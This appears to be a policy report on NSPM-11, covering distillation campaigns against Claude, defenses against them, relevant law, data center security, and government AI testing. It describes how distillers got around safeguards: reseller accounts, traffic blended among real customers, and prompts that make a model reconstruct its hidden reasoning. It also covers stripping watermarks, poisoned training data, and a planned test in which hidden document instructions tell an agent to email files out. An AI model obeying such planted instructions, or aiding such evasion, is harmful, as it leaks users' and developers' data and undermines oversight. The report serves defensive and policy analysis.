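Each account in a large campaign can look ordinary. Anthropic's figures for the Alibaba campaign, which ran for 45 days from April 22 to June 5, are 28.8 million exchanges across 25,000 accounts. That averages 1,152 exchanges per account, or about 26 a day, which a programmer working with an AI assistant could send in a morning.

A limit of 100 exchanges a day would not have affected the average account. A limit of 10 would have, but it would also have driven away paying customers, and the operators could have kept up their 640,000 exchanges a day by expanding to 64,000 accounts. Limits still help against careless operators, because some of their accounts may be much busier than average. The September advisory advises developers to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum use.

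The campaign would also have gotten past the strictest defense against weight theft. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, the 28.8 million answers would have used about 2 percent of the capacity of a 10-megabit-per-second connection over those 45 days.

### Defenses and what they cost

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Chinese laboratories get around this by using resellers, which the agencies call "transfer stations", that open accounts in bulk and sell access for a fraction of the official price. To block them, a developer could demand identity documents and proof that a business exists. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and startups, the types that resellers exploited most often.

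Those are also the customers least likely to have a company registration or a long payment history, so stricter checks will turn some of them away. Checking only heavy users would be cheaper, but at 26 exchanges a day, most of the accounts in the Alibaba campaign might never have triggered a check. People can also lend or sell verified accounts. According to the advisory, StepFun pooled accounts belonging to its employees. When a cloud company resells a model, the developer may not know who the final customer is.

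A developer can detect coordinated accounts by looking for shared payment cards, matching schedules and prompts that follow one template. Anthropic says it caught DeepSeek partly this way. The operators of these accounts respond by hiding among real customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones.

False alarms are the main drawback of detection. Suppose a developer has 50 million accounts, 25,000 of them run by a distiller, and its detector catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging one innocent account in a thousand. It would flag 22,500 distilling accounts and about 50,000 innocent ones. Evidence that links many accounts would reduce the errors, but a company whose 500 employees use the same prompt template may also look like a distillation campaign.

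If the developer closes a flagged account, the operator notices and opens another. The agencies therefore suggest secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers, for instance with shallower reasoning, while telling legitimate safety researchers about any change. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. That could do real harm in medicine or engineering. The objection is weaker against another technique the agencies list, varying the style of an answer or reaching the same correct result by a different route.

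A developer can hide a model's reasoning by showing customers only the final answer or a summary of how the model reached it, which withholds some of the most useful training material. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek responded by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result may differ from Claude's actual reasoning, but a student model can still learn from it.

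Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts honest customers, who can't see where the model made a mistake. It offers little protection for AI agents, because a coding agent has to show the commands it runs and the files it changes, and those actions are much of what a rival wants to copy. Agentic coding and tool use were MiniMax's main targets.

**Marking outputs.** A developer can watermark a model's text by using a secret key to make the model slightly favor certain words when several would fit. Readers don't notice, but a statistical test can find the pattern given enough text. A student model trained on the text picks up some of the same preferences. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that such training can be detected with high confidence even when only 5 percent of the training text is watermarked.

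A watermark gives a developer evidence that copying has occurred but does not prevent it. It could still be valuable, because American developers can download the weights of many leading Chinese models and test them for as long as they like. But a distiller can have another model paraphrase the answers before training on them. Pan and colleagues showed in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) that targeted paraphrasing can remove the inherited watermark. Translation, as in the Shanghai project, would probably weaken it too. Watermarks are harder to hide in computer code because it has fewer interchangeable words.

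**Sharing indicators between companies.** A campaign that spreads its requests across Claude, GPT and Gemini may look small to each developer. If Anthropic shares the payment details and network addresses it has linked to a reseller, OpenAI and Google can search their records for them. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI labs and cloud companies, and some of its attributions relied on partners who had seen the same operators.

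Antitrust law complicates such exchanges, however. Anthropic's June letter asked Congress to clarify the rules so that laboratories can share methods of detecting distillation, according to RANE's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of more distillation attacks* (2026). The agencies called for more sharing in September, but SecureWorld notes that they did not say who would organize it or what legal protection companies would get. Sharing can also spread mistakes, so a startup that one developer wrongly flags could lose access to every leading model at once.

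None of these measures is enough by itself, and a determined laboratory will probably always get some answers. A developer can realistically aim to make each useful answer more expensive and to detect campaigns sooner. Early detection matters because a campaign can quickly shift to a new model. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

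### What an agency can add

An intelligence agency can help most by identifying who is behind an account. A developer may see only that 300 accounts connect through a reseller in a third country. The NSA might know from intercepted messages that a particular Chinese laboratory pays that reseller. With that information, the developer could treat the 300 accounts as one customer and look for other accounts that behave the same way.

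Developers can identify some of the operators behind distillation attacks without government help. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. The advisory describes some operators removing such metadata automatically, and government help will matter more as operators get better at this. An agency could also warn a developer before a campaign starts, or tell two companies that the same operator is targeting both.

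Unlike developers, the government can also impose penalties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" when covert distillation amounts to intellectual property theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). It is less clear whether the administration will follow through. As of June, the Commerce Department had held off on blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, even though an interagency committee had judged the company a national security risk.

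An agency generally can't see the requests unless the developer hands them over. Some contain customers' medical questions or business secrets, and many customers would object to the NSA reading them. Section 4(c) gives agencies no power to close an account or make a developer check identities. Agencies also can't retrieve answers that a rival has already saved. Linking an account to a Chinese company doesn't prove that the Chinese government ordered the campaign, and the September advisory is worded cautiously on this point.

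### Which law an attack breaks

Distillation itself is legal, but using a model's answers to build a competitor can break the developer's terms of service, which is a breach of contract. A developer could sue, but it would have to show who was behind thousands of false names and then collect damages from a company whose assets are mostly in China.

A trade-secret claim would carry heavier penalties. Toner suggests that if distillation lets a rival recreate a developer's training data, a court might consider this acquiring a trade secret by improper means. Federal law counts misrepresentation as improper, which fits the use of fraudulent accounts. But it expressly permits reverse engineering, and a defendant could argue that this includes studying the answers a product gives to paying customers. The developer would also have to explain how something it sells to millions of people is a secret.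 The model's hidden reasoning is a better candidate for a trade secret than its ordinary answers.

Other laws fit no better:

- Copyright protects works by human authors, so a developer would struggle to claim it in text that a model wrote.
- The main federal hacking law prohibits access without authorization. In 2021 the Supreme Court interpreted it narrowly, and merely misusing access that a company has granted is probably not enough. Returning under a new name after a ban might be.
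- Export controls do not currently cover unauthorized distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced on April 22, would require the government to assess these attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Sanctions would avoid the difficulty of suing, but they need a definition of the offense that excludes ordinary distillation. A definition based on fraudulent accounts and evasion of bans would be easier to apply than one based on what a customer plans to do with the model's answers.

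### How much of the narrowing gap distillation explains

Research on how much a student model gains from its teacher has produced mixed results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first judged the models competitive with ChatGPT, but further tests showed that they had mostly learned its style. They improved little on tasks that the training examples did not cover. The researchers concluded that building a better base model would help more than imitation.

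Later results with reasoning models were much stronger. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model, R1, describes training a smaller open model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The smaller model solved 73 percent of the problems on a hard mathematics contest, compared with 80 percent for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it reached only 47 percent. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues raised another open model's score on the same contest from 27 percent to 50 percent using only 1,000 examples with reasoning from a Google model.

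These experiments suggest that distillation is very good at drawing out skills for which the student model already has the groundwork, but can't easily supply that groundwork. At 1,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would come to about 29 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. But there were 36 times as many exchanges as examples DeepSeek used to train its student models. That comparison is rough because some exchanges would have been single steps in longer tasks, but the campaign was large enough to matter in the last stages of training.

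An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The September advisory calls it the core of the six companies' development strategy. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 because it leaves out the cost of the data the company obtained through distillation. They did not publish their own estimate, according to SecureWorld.

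Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the primary factor, and describes Chinese AI scientists as innovative. Kratsios conceded in the April memorandum that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times.

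China's government denies the accusation and defends the practice. In a July 27 statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce says the American claims lack evidence and points to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. That argument is weaker than it looks because distillation can be fast. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, and Muennighoff and colleagues trained their student model in under half an hour.

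The ministry also accuses Washington of a double standard, saying it understands that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) reports that American developers do build on Chinese models, but the products described use models that their makers released openly, which is different from opening fraudulent accounts. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a more awkward comparison when he pointed out that Anthropic trained its own models on huge amounts of internet data without asking permission (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

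In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials took a milder position, calling distillation a standard technique and saying they were open to acting where it amounted to theft. They made no concrete commitments. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but contain no instruction for companies to distill American models.

This evidence suggests that distillation helps Chinese developers improve their models much faster in particular skills, such as coding and reasoning, but that they could not have used it so well without strong models of their own. A direct test would compare two versions of a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, one trained with answers from American models and one without, and only Moonshot could run that test.

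Toner's advice applies to the officials who run the partnerships whichever side is right. She warns that focusing narrowly on distillation could draw effort away from other threats, and she recommends measures that also work against hackers and fraudsters, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse.

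## Protecting data centers

Section 4(c) also allows agencies to help improve "the physical and cyber security of our Nation's data centers". That phrase covers all of the several thousand data centers in the United States, most of which run ordinary services such as websites, payrolls and hospital records. But the stated purpose of the partnerships is to secure the most advanced American AI, so officials could reasonably start with the buildings where developers train frontier models or store their weights.

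Officials also have to decide how much of each building to cover. In the White House text, the definition of "AI technology stack" doesn't mention power or cooling, which the chips need to run, though "related infrastructure" could cover both. Section 4(c) doesn't use the term, so an official who wants to help inspect a cooling plant can rely on the words "physical and cyber security" instead.

Treating a private data center as a national security asset could mean that the government helps defend it against foreign states, restricts the owner's choice of equipment, employees or buyers, or both. NSPM-11 offers some help with defense but imposes none of these restrictions, which depend on the site's legal status.

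### The legal status of a private data center

Most large data centers probably count as critical infrastructure. Biden's memorandum *Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) uses the term for assets and systems so vital that losing them would seriously harm the country. The government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy and water, and gives each a lead agency.

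Data centers fall partly under the information technology sector and partly under communications, instead of having their own critical infrastructure sector, as Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told a House subcommittee in April. CISA leads the government's work with both sectors, which includes coordinating with industry and leading the response to attacks. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) therefore overstates the gap when it concludes that no agency has these responsibilities for data centers. But CISA's latest publicly available plan for communications dates from 2015, long before anyone built data centers for frontier AI.

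Several groups tried to change this in 2026. At the April hearing, an official from the trade group USTelecom favored a separate council for data centers, and Montgomery suggested a sector that would combine data centers with cloud companies, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. Britain already treats data centers as a separate sector. In August, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed an AI sector that would include models, weights, chips and data centers. There were still 16 sectors that month, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

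CISA has changed how it chooses whom to help. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency was shifting its attention from broad sectors to the "crown jewels" that adversaries are most likely to attack (GovCIO, *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*). Under a system of government and industry councils that began in July, CISA's director can add a single company to an existing sector. By November the agency had picked about 100 vital companies for talks about their security (Starks, 2026, *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*). A data center company could therefore get close attention from CISA without a new sector for data centers.

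Critical infrastructure status brings few duties. A 2022 law requires companies to report cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and CISA has to define by regulation which companies and incidents the law covers. CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* points out that the law sets no minimum level of security. The status also gives companies access to free threat intelligence, security software and help after an attack. Executive Order 14409 directs CISA to make security tools easier to get, but the examples in the Federal Register text are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which need free software much more than Amazon does.

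A data center has stricter duties if it is a cleared defense contractor facility. A company can get this status only if an agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for a contract that requires access to classified information. The company must then get clearances for its key managers, run an insider threat program, report suspicious contacts and limit the influence of any foreign owners. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, a Pentagon agency, reviews the company's security, warns it about foreign spies and pays for its employees' clearance investigations. But the rules protect classified work, so they don't cover weights that a developer keeps in a cloud company's ordinary building, even if the company has a cleared building next door.

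On a government site, an agency controls the land or building and is responsible for protecting it. It can post armed guards, and trespassing on a military base is a federal crime. Any national security systems there fall under the binding rules of the White House's NSPM-12. Private companies can also build on federal land, and in July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including the Idaho National Laboratory, for private AI data centers. The lease can set security conditions, but being on federal land does not make a company's commercial servers national security systems.

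NSPM-11 does not put a data center in any of these three positions. It does not create a sector, sponsor a clearance or transfer property, so a company that joins a partnership keeps its existing legal status. After an attack, the partnership alone would not require the owner to report the attack or an agency to respond.

### Attacks on data centers

Military strikes on commercial data centers became a practical concern in March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged. One strike caused little disruption, according to Montgomery, but another cut off transportation, food delivery and financial services for millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi.

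In mid-September, Amazon said that it could not restart several of the damaged sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that these included its Bahrain facility and one of its data zones in the Emirates, and that customers had to move their work to other regions. Some customers' data cannot be recovered, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

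Iran also claimed in July that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). This claim is much less well documented than the March drone strikes.

Cloud companies normally divide a region into separate zones, so that a fire or power failure in one leaves the others running. This protects well against accidents, which rarely strike two zones at once, but an enemy can attack several together. The United Arab Emirates is now considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

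Iran said it wanted to identify the data centers' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Iran's statement shows how an enemy might justify attacking a cloud company that also works for the Pentagon, though it does not establish that these buildings met that test.

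Iran's drones can reach the Gulf but not the continental United States. Montgomery expects Russia and China to use cyberattacks on American territory sooner than missiles. A Chinese hacking campaign known as Volt Typhoon has already broken into American energy, water and transportation networks, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a future crisis. Such an attack could cut off a data center's electricity or water even if the hackers never entered the data center's own network.

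An accidental outage gives some idea of the damage an attack could do. In October 2025, a fault in one Amazon cloud region disrupted banks, airlines and phone companies for less than a day. Montgomery says it may have cost the world economy billions of dollars.

### Six layers to protect

Limiting outgoing data makes model weights harder to copy but doesn't keep the cooling system running, so a data center needs separate protection for each of the layers below.

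| Layer | Threat | Workable measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and perimeter | Intruders, vehicles, drones | Barriers far from the building, searches at the door, drone detection | A tester walks into the server room unchallenged |
| Power and cooling controls | A hacker shuts off the cooling | A separate control network, manual overrides | A setting changes without a work order |
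| Hardware and its supply chain | Altered, fake or stolen parts | Sealed shipments, checks of serial numbers and built-in software | A part doesn't match its record |
| Management networks | One stolen password controls thousands of servers | No internet connection, physical login keys, recorded sessions | A login from an unlisted computer |
| Staff and contractors | A technician plants a device | Access by zone, two people for sensitive work, skilled escorts | An escort can't explain what the technician did |
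| Tenants sharing machines | One customer reads another's data | Separate machines for model weights | A tester finds data planted in another account |

**Site and perimeter.** Fences and guards can stop a person or a truck, but a private owner has few options against a drone. Federal law bans signal jammers and treats drones as aircraft, so the owner generally may not jam a drone or shoot it down. The owner can detect the drone, call the authorities and plan for the possible loss of part of the site.

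Preparing for that loss is harder for AI than for most computing. Amazon's Gulf customers could move because an ordinary website can run almost anywhere. A developer training a model on 100,000 chips would struggle to find another 100,000 idle ones. The developer can at least store copies of the model elsewhere to avoid starting again, but each copy gives thieves another target.

**Power and cooling controls.** Small industrial computers run a data center's pumps, chillers and circuit breakers. Owners often connect them to a network so that a supplier can monitor them remotely, and a hacker may be able to use the same connection. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for owners, lists these controls among the main reasons foreign adversaries find data centers attractive. In April, federal agencies warned that Iran's attacks on industrial controls in the United States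 were already disrupting operations and costing money.

Suppose a rack of AI chips uses 130 kilowatts, and its share of the cooling system holds 200 liters of water. If a hacker stops the chillers but leaves the pumps running, the water warms by about 9 degrees Celsius a minute. The chips would soon shut down automatically to avoid damage. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day in lost rent.

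Hackers can also destroy power equipment. In a 2007 test at the Idaho National Laboratory, researchers wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator with commands that opened and closed its circuit breakers out of step with the grid. Data centers use similar generators for backup power. The laboratory belongs to the Department of Energy, which co-leads the partnerships, so the government has skills in this area that few AI companies can match.

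An owner can put the controls on a separate network and open the supplier's remote connection only for scheduled work. Staff on every shift should also practice running the cooling by hand, because a manual override is of little use to people who have never tried it.

**Hardware and its supply chain.** Buying American equipment gives limited protection, so a data center has to keep its equipment updated wherever it came from. In a campaign called Salt Typhoon, Chinese hackers broke into at least nine American telecommunications and internet companies, and Montgomery notes that they got in through flaws in routers from Cisco, an American company. AI chips are also worth stealing, because export controls make them scarce in China. Regular checks of serial numbers can reveal missing or substituted chips.

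**Management networks.** A server usually contains a second, smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. It lets a technician restart the server or replace its software remotely, even when the server is switched off. A company with 50,000 servers could hardly operate without these controllers. An attacker who takes one over can interfere with the server below the operating system, where ordinary security software may not detect it.

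In June 2025, CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in AMI's controller software, which several large server makers use. The flaw let them bypass the login. An update fixes it, but the owner has to find every affected server and may have to interrupt a training run to install the update.

**Staff and contractors.** Escorting an outside technician is useful only if the escort understands the work. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had engineers in China helping to maintain Pentagon cloud systems. Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", entered the commands for them but often lacked the skill to recognize a harmful one. Microsoft then stopped using engineers in China for this work. North Korean operatives have also used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs at large American companies, so an owner should meet anyone with administrative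 access in person.

Cloud companies often divide a machine among several customers and rely on software to keep them apart. In July 2025 the security firm Wiz described a flaw in Nvidia software that let one customer take over the whole machine with only three lines of code. A developer can avoid this risk by renting whole machines, but they cost more because the cloud company can't sell their idle time to anyone else.

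### Overseas sites, shared clouds and foreign equipment

It is unclear whether Section 4(c) covers Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. "Our Nation's data centers" could mean data centers on American soil or those that American companies own anywhere. The narrower meaning is more natural. But the list of services gives only examples, and an American frontier model is still American technology when it runs in Abu Dhabi, so agencies could share a warning about a planned attack there under either reading.

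American officials would need the host country's consent to inspect a data center abroad or test its guards, and air defense depends on the host's forces or on American forces it has invited. The United States has more influence over the chips, because it can attach conditions to their sale that bind the buyer, as nothing in NSPM-11 does. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to an Emirati and a Saudi company, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

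The directive also does not tell companies which models they may run abroad. Defense Department contract rules require cloud companies to keep the department's data in the United States, in U.S. territories or on department premises, unless a contracting officer approves another location. A developer could sensibly apply a similar rule to its best unreleased model and serve foreign customers with older models.

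In a rented cloud shared with foreign customers, the NSA needs the cloud company's consent before it can test the company's building or management network. Even if the company agrees, its other customers may object. For example, a German manufacturer that rents machines in Virginia would not want the NSA watching its traffic, and it could move to a European competitor.

The parties can avoid most of this conflict by limiting the government's help. The NSA could give the cloud company a list of hostile network addresses, and the company could search for them itself without handing over any customer's records. Government testers could be restricted to a section that only the developer rents. That would leave the shared management network untested, so the cloud company would have to hire private testers for it and show the developer the results.

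Foreign-made power equipment falls more clearly within the clause, at least if it is inside the data center. Montgomery warns against building Chinese-made parts into power grid controls. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. Nobody has publicly shown that China used the devices for sabotage, but such a device could let an outsider bypass the owner's firewall.

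Replacing all foreign equipment would take years, because large transformers are scarce and the United States imports most of them. An owner can reduce the risk sooner by replacing or removing only the parts that can receive commands. A transformer's steel core and copper windings can't receive commands, but the electronic controller attached to it might receive them from Beijing. The owner can replace the controller, remove any modem and keep the transformer.

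The utility's substation outside the fence is harder to cover because it isn't part of the data center and its owner may not know about the partnership. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, former Homeland Security official Dave Wulf points out that an attack on a water system or substation could take down a data center that every other sector relies on. The Energy Department already works with power companies as the lead agency for their sector. It could include the utility in the data center's exercise, but only if the utility is willing.

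### Who pays

Because NSPM-11 provides no money, the owner of a data center pays for nearly all of its protection and passes the cost on to tenants. This is affordable for the largest sites, since adding $500 million of security to a $50 billion campus would raise its cost by 1 percent. A small company that rents out part of one building can't spread the cost in the same way, and an AI developer might rent from it because it is cheap.

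War damage is different because commercial property insurance usually excludes it. An owner can reasonably pay to keep out thieves and hackers, but it can't buy an air defense system. It would probably be fairest for the owner to pay for ordinary security and the government to pay for whatever only a state can do, such as collecting intelligence on foreign military plans.

Civilian government help for data centers is shrinking. CISA is already short of staff, and Trump's budget for next year proposed cutting up to $707 million and another 766 jobs from the agency, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). CISA has said, however, that it plans to hire more than 300 people for its most important work. Montgomery told Congress that 40 percent of jobs in key areas were vacant and that CISA had nearly closed the division that works with industry. These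 shortages could limit the agency's free site visits.

### The industry's objections

Some in the industry see no need for a new legal category. Scott Algeier, who runs the information technology industry's center for sharing threat information, told the April hearing that data centers were already part of the discussions on critical infrastructure. His center has a special group for them. Montgomery and USTelecom reply that data centers have enough problems in common to justify their own forum. Both sides may be right, since a group can exchange warnings effectively without settling which agency takes charge after an attack.

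A new sector could also cause a dispute among agencies. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official who now works for a defense contractor, told CyberScoop that the attempt to create a sector for space had stalled over which agency would lead it. Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's risk center, warned that the existing 16 sectors vary widely in how they function. CISA's director can already add the few companies that host frontier models to existing sectors, and these concerns are good reasons to begin there.

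Companies also worry about what happens to the information they share about security weaknesses. The Department of Homeland Security suspended the old system of councils in 2025, and some companies then canceled meetings and withheld findings. The new system exempts key meetings from public transparency laws, according to CyberScoop. But Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* argues that the new system's charter omits the old protection against liability. Accounts differ on whether the new rules include that protection, so a company's lawyers may well advise silence until the department clarifies them.

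The most serious objection is that a partnership with the Department of War could make a data center look like a military target. Iran's explanation for its strikes gives owners some reason to fear this. Under the laws of war, however, a building's status depends on how it is used, and a commercial site doesn't become a military one because the NSA warned its owner about hackers. Running military software there does create a risk. A cloud company can reduce the danger to its other customers by putting that work in a separate building, though an enemy may not know or care which building it is in.

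## Securing the AI systems and computing facilities the government uses

Trump can order agencies to protect the AI they run, regardless of who built it. NSPM-11 requires three products that should put that order into practice: a roadmap for secure computing under Section 4(b), a strategy with baseline security practices under Section 5(e), and standard testing methods under Section 5(f). It specifies very little about their contents, so officials could meet each deadline with a document too vague to use.

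### The computing roadmap and the test range

A usable roadmap would give each planned facility's purpose, classification level, number of chips, power supply, budget and opening date. It would also name the strongest attacker each facility must withstand.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training a new one, so the number of chips the government needs depends on what it uses them for. Suppose 100,000 national security employees have an AI assistant, and 5 percent of them are using it at any moment. If each active user receives 50 tokens a second, together they need 250,000 tokens a second. If a server with eight AI chips produces 5,000 tokens a second, 50 servers, or 400 chips, are enough. If each active user instead runs 20 AI agents at once, they need 8,000 chips, still far below the 100,000 that a developer might use to train a frontier model. The real number would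 be higher, since Secret and Top Secret networks need separate machines and each network needs spare capacity.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for military and intelligence data centers that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Level 5, the highest on the scale for protecting model weights, covers these attackers.

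The plan also called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, leading the work (ANSI, 2025). Section 4(b) doesn't mention NIST, though those writing the roadmap may consult other agencies.

Builders need those standards before they choose a site, because shielding and wide perimeters are expensive to add later. The standards should specify things an inspector can measure, such as how much electromagnetic signal escapes through the outer wall, how many hours the cooling runs on backup power, and how long the guards can hold off an armed team, because "resistant" to a foreign state is too vague to inspect. Since the level 5 rules are still a draft, agencies could sensibly begin with data centers that only run finished models and leave room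 on the same sites for training later. RAND thinks builders can start on these data centers now.

Under the Action Plan, the Pentagon should also arrange emergency access to commercial computing. That would help in a war, but sensitive work could end up in less secure buildings when attacks are most likely. The roadmap should therefore specify which work may move and which must stop if the government's own facilities fail.

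The test range in Section 4(b) would let agencies try out AI without endangering real operations. A good one would contain copies of agency networks filled with invented documents. Testers could hide an instruction in one document, such as an order to email the whole folder to an outside address, and see whether an AI agent obeys it. They could also cut a network link or feed the system faulty sensor data to check whether it keeps working outside its intended conditions, as NSPM-11 requires.

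The Pentagon has to coordinate the range with two similar projects. The Action Plan called for a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, created a task force on AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments for experiments and training, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The same machines could probably serve all three, but only if the roadmap puts someone in charge of sharing them.

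### The baseline security practices

Guidance that the NSA's AI Security Center published with allied agencies in April 2024 is a good starting point for the Section 5(e) baseline. It is written for organizations that run AI systems built by others, as government agencies usually do. Among other things, it advises them to get the developer's account of likely threats, isolate the model from other software, restrict access to the weights, log the system's inputs and outputs, and test again after every update.

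That guidance is advice, but a baseline has to set a minimum, so each practice needs to be stated in a form that an inspector can check. The table gives some possible forms.

| Risk | Possible minimum | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered model files | The system loads only files with a valid digital signature | Offer it an altered file |
| Poisoned training data | The agency records where each dataset came from | Trace a sample back to its source |
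| Stolen weights | A short list of people can read the files | Compare the list with the access log |
| A malicious insider | Two people approve every change | Try to make a change alone |
| A bad update | The previous version stays ready for use | Time the switch back |
| An attack in progress | Staff report incidents by a fixed deadline | Stage an incident and time the report |

A digital signature shows only that nobody has changed a file since the developer signed it. If a spy had already poisoned the training data, the developer would unknowingly sign the damaged model and every agency would accept it. The baseline therefore has to cover the developer's data and suppliers as well as the finished file. For a commercial model, the agency can get information about the data and suppliers only through its contract.

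One minimum for every system would also be too strict for some and too weak for others. An assistant that drafts travel requests doesn't need as much protection as a model that identifies missile launchers. A short list of requirements for every system, with stricter ones added for systems whose failure could kill someone or expose secrets, would be easier to follow.

Congress has ordered several overlapping documents. Section 6601, in the intelligence provisions of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), requires the NSA Director to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to produce a department-wide policy on AI security, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. The department also had to report to Congress by August 31 on its current practices, the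 gaps in them and the commercial tools for protecting AI while it runs, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. A supplier that sells to both the Army and the CIA could end up with several lists of rules. A single list under Section 5(e) that marks which law or directive each item satisfies could prevent this.

The Pentagon's push for speed threatens the baseline more than duplication does. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that the department's AI strategy ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment". The strategy also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" to eliminate whatever slows AI down. Encouragingly, Kraus thinks cybersecurity is one area where the Pentagon and Congress agree. But officials waiting for a new model would see a rule that delays it by a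 month as a barrier.

### Standard methods for testing and verification

Section 5(f) covers four activities that the Pentagon groups as "test, evaluation, verification and validation". Roughly, testers measure what a system does, judge whether that is good enough, check that it meets its specification, and confirm that it works for the job people have to do.

The methods should require separate results for each important task, because a dangerous failure may barely change the average. Suppose a model overlooks one type of missile launcher in satellite photographs because it was trained on doctored data. If that launcher appears in one photograph out of 1,000, missing it every time lowers the model's score by only 0.1 percentage points, and a tester who looked only at overall accuracy would approve the model.

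Agencies should state how many trials a reliability claim requires. If a system passes 300 independent trials without a failure, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Both figures assume that the trials resemble real use. An adversary will look for unusual inputs that nobody tried, so agencies need people to attack the system as well as a long list of routine questions.

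For high-security systems, the methods must also include ways to check that a delivered system meets its requirements and to make sure it continues to meet them. Comparing weight files is not enough for either, since a vendor can change a model's behavior without changing the weights, by rewriting its standing instructions, its content filters or the list of tools it may use. The methods should require retesting after each of those changes, with a short test for small changes and a full one for a new model.

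Earlier directives also cover part of this work. Section 1533 of the defense act required the Pentagon to set up, by June 2026, a team to assess AI models, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The team's framework has to include testing procedures and security requirements, and Kraus writes that the department will use it on all its major AI systems. Section 6603 requires testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies, and Breaking Defense reported that the Action Plan had already called for an intelligence standard on AI assurance. Common methods would save the most time if the CIA could accept a test that the Air Force had already run. That would require a shared format for results and some trust in the other agency's testers.

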